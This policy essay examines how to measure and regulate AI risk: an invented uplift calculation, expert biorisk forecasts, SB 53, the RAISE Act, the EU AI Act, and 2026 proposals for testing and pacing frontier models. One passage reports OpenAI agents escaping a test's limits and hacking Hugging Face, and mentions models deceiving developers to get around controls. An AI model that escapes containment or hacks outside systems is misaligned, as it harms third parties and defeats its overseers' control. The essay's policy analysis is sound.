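Here *G* is the number of groups willing to attempt a very large attack, *a* is the number of serious attempts each makes in a year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* is the average damage if it does. A model's uplift is the difference it makes to these factors. All the figures below are invented, and an attempt succeeds if it causes at least $1 billion in damage.

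| | Without the model | With the model, central estimate | With the model, higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Serious attempts by each group per year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected successes per year | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Average damage | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $60 million | $120 million | $240 million |
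| Added by the model | | 0.03 attacks, $60 million | 0.09 attacks, $180 million |

Suppose the law lets a model add no more than 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. The model passes on the central estimate of one added attack every 33 years, but fails on the higher estimate of one every 11 years. The estimates differ only in the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is 1 in 1,000 in the first and 1 in 500 in the second. A laboratory would need roughly 10,000 realistic trials to tell these chances apart by the usual statistical standards, and an attack on an imitation network might not go the way a real one would.

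Some inputs are even harder to test. No laboratory can measure how many more criminal groups will attempt an attack because of the model. If 15 more tried, the model would add 0.06 attacks a year and miss the risk target, even if the chance of success stayed at 1 in 1,000.

A limit for each model also wouldn't limit the total risk from all models. If the 30 groups divided their attempts equally among three equally capable models, then on the higher estimate each model would add 0.03 attacks a year and meet the limit, but the total would still be 0.09. The Dutch limits for individual stretches of dike have the same weakness.

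In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but the researchers found that a model had already done it. If DNA orders were also screened and models had stronger safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

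With a limit of 1% a year, that one test result would push the estimated risk over the limit, and the two precautions would bring it back within the limit. All three percentages are opinions, so an adviser could not use them to prove that a government had exceeded its limit. But they show which precautions experts think would matter most, and an adviser can check whether ministers have adopted those precautions.

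### Holding companies to their own rules

Most current AI laws ask companies to write their own standards, which avoids having to choose an acceptable level of risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says California trusts developers to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The table covers the main duties of large developers. Some details of the New York and Illinois laws come from the news site The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster.

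| Rules | Start | What developers must do | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
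| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office can demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

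In California, each company writes its own code and has to follow it, whereas the Cadbury Committee let companies depart from a shared code if they explained why. A California company can change its code, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

A state official can punish a developer for breaking a promise much more easily than for promising too little. A company that commits to strict tests takes on more legal risk than a rival with a vague framework, so the law may encourage cautious lawyers to remove the details that an adviser could check. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Singer and colleagues identify the frameworks' level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make.

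The Illinois audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework in private. But an auditor can judge more confidently whether the company ran the tests it promised than whether those tests were enough. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define measurable levels of risk, say which they consider acceptable, and justify the choice. The AI Office can challenge that justification. This is the strongest of the four arrangements, although the company still proposes the level. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

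If companies reported incidents, an adviser could count them every year. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside the law, depending on how the company interprets that exception.

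The EU's incident-reporting duty also depends on a disputed definition. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

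The UK still relies on voluntary commitments from developers. After the Hugging Face hack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what reporting requirements existed, whether they were adequate, and whether the government was considering new laws. She had no standard against which to test a claim that the requirements were adequate.

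Even with complete reporting rules, a rise in reports could mean only that companies are being more honest, as with laboratory accidents. An adviser might do better to count how many known incidents the regulator first heard about from the company, and how many from the victim or the press. A company could improve these numbers only by reporting more incidents or having fewer of them.

### The proposals of 2026

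By the summer some developers were asking for stricter laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, accepted that transparency was no longer enough. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for outside experts to test models for risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Decoder reports that he compared this to aircraft inspection, with an agency able to block or withdraw a model. The comparison overstates how developed AI inspection is, because aircraft inspectors already have detailed standards to apply, while AI inspectors would first have to agree on some.

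In September the leading developers signed an accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes commitments to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and says the government was considering whether to make them legally binding. For now the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

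On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.
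- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advanced across the industry.

The waiting period is the easiest part to measure. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested 60 to 90 days. Anthropic currently waits 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But somebody would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none of which counted.

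Moderating the speed of the whole industry would be harder. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. A regulator would need a measure of capability that stayed useful for longer than FrontierMath did. On the same day as Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made an even more ambitious suggestion for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. There is no agreed unit for measuring how far an AI surpasses human intelligence.

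David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could afford the fixed costs of these rules, but businesses that make many small custom models could not. This is a serious objection to putting evaluators inside every company, but a weaker one if the law covers only developers with very large revenues, as the main state duties do. VandeHei and Allen note that small models can be dangerous too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting smaller developers would address Sacks's objection but increase this risk.

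Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models, according to VandeHei and Allen. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says self-regulation is not a complete solution, since a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Democrats will control Congress from January and have promised to act, but one political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

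The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. None of the four contains a number, and a government could sign up to them all without changing much. The compact may become more specific, because the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

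The institute has been frank about what such standards can achieve. In its letter to Burnham, quoted by Faisal, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations". This blunt public advice was followed within a day by a call for international action. But the institute is part of the government, and it published the letter at the prime minister's request.

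### No goal for the government itself

None of these laws or proposals sets a measurable goal for how well a government protects people from AI. Their deadlines, fines and thresholds apply almost entirely to companies. California must publish a yearly summary of incident reports from 2027, but this is a process standard, which the state can meet however serious the incidents are. In the UK, the latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that covers AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. This funding is an input, and the share for AI testing is not clear from the total.

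An adviser could therefore report that a company missed a deadline, but would struggle to measure how far ministers had fallen short. The government could change that without first agreeing on an acceptable probability of disaster. For example, it could promise that the AI Security Institute would test every new model trained with more than 10^26 operations before its release in the UK, and publish a summary within 30 days. If developers released 12 such models in a year and the institute tested nine, the shortfall would be three. Compute would be useful here for determining which models to count, even though it indicates little about how dangerous they are.

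Ministers would have to explain each of the three. They might say that a developer had refused access, which would be a good argument for making access compulsory. An adviser could also put the target in a recommendation before ministers had accepted it, as the Financial Policy Committee did with its limit on large mortgages. Testing all 12 models would not show that any of them was safe, so the adviser would have to publish the test results as well as the number of tests.
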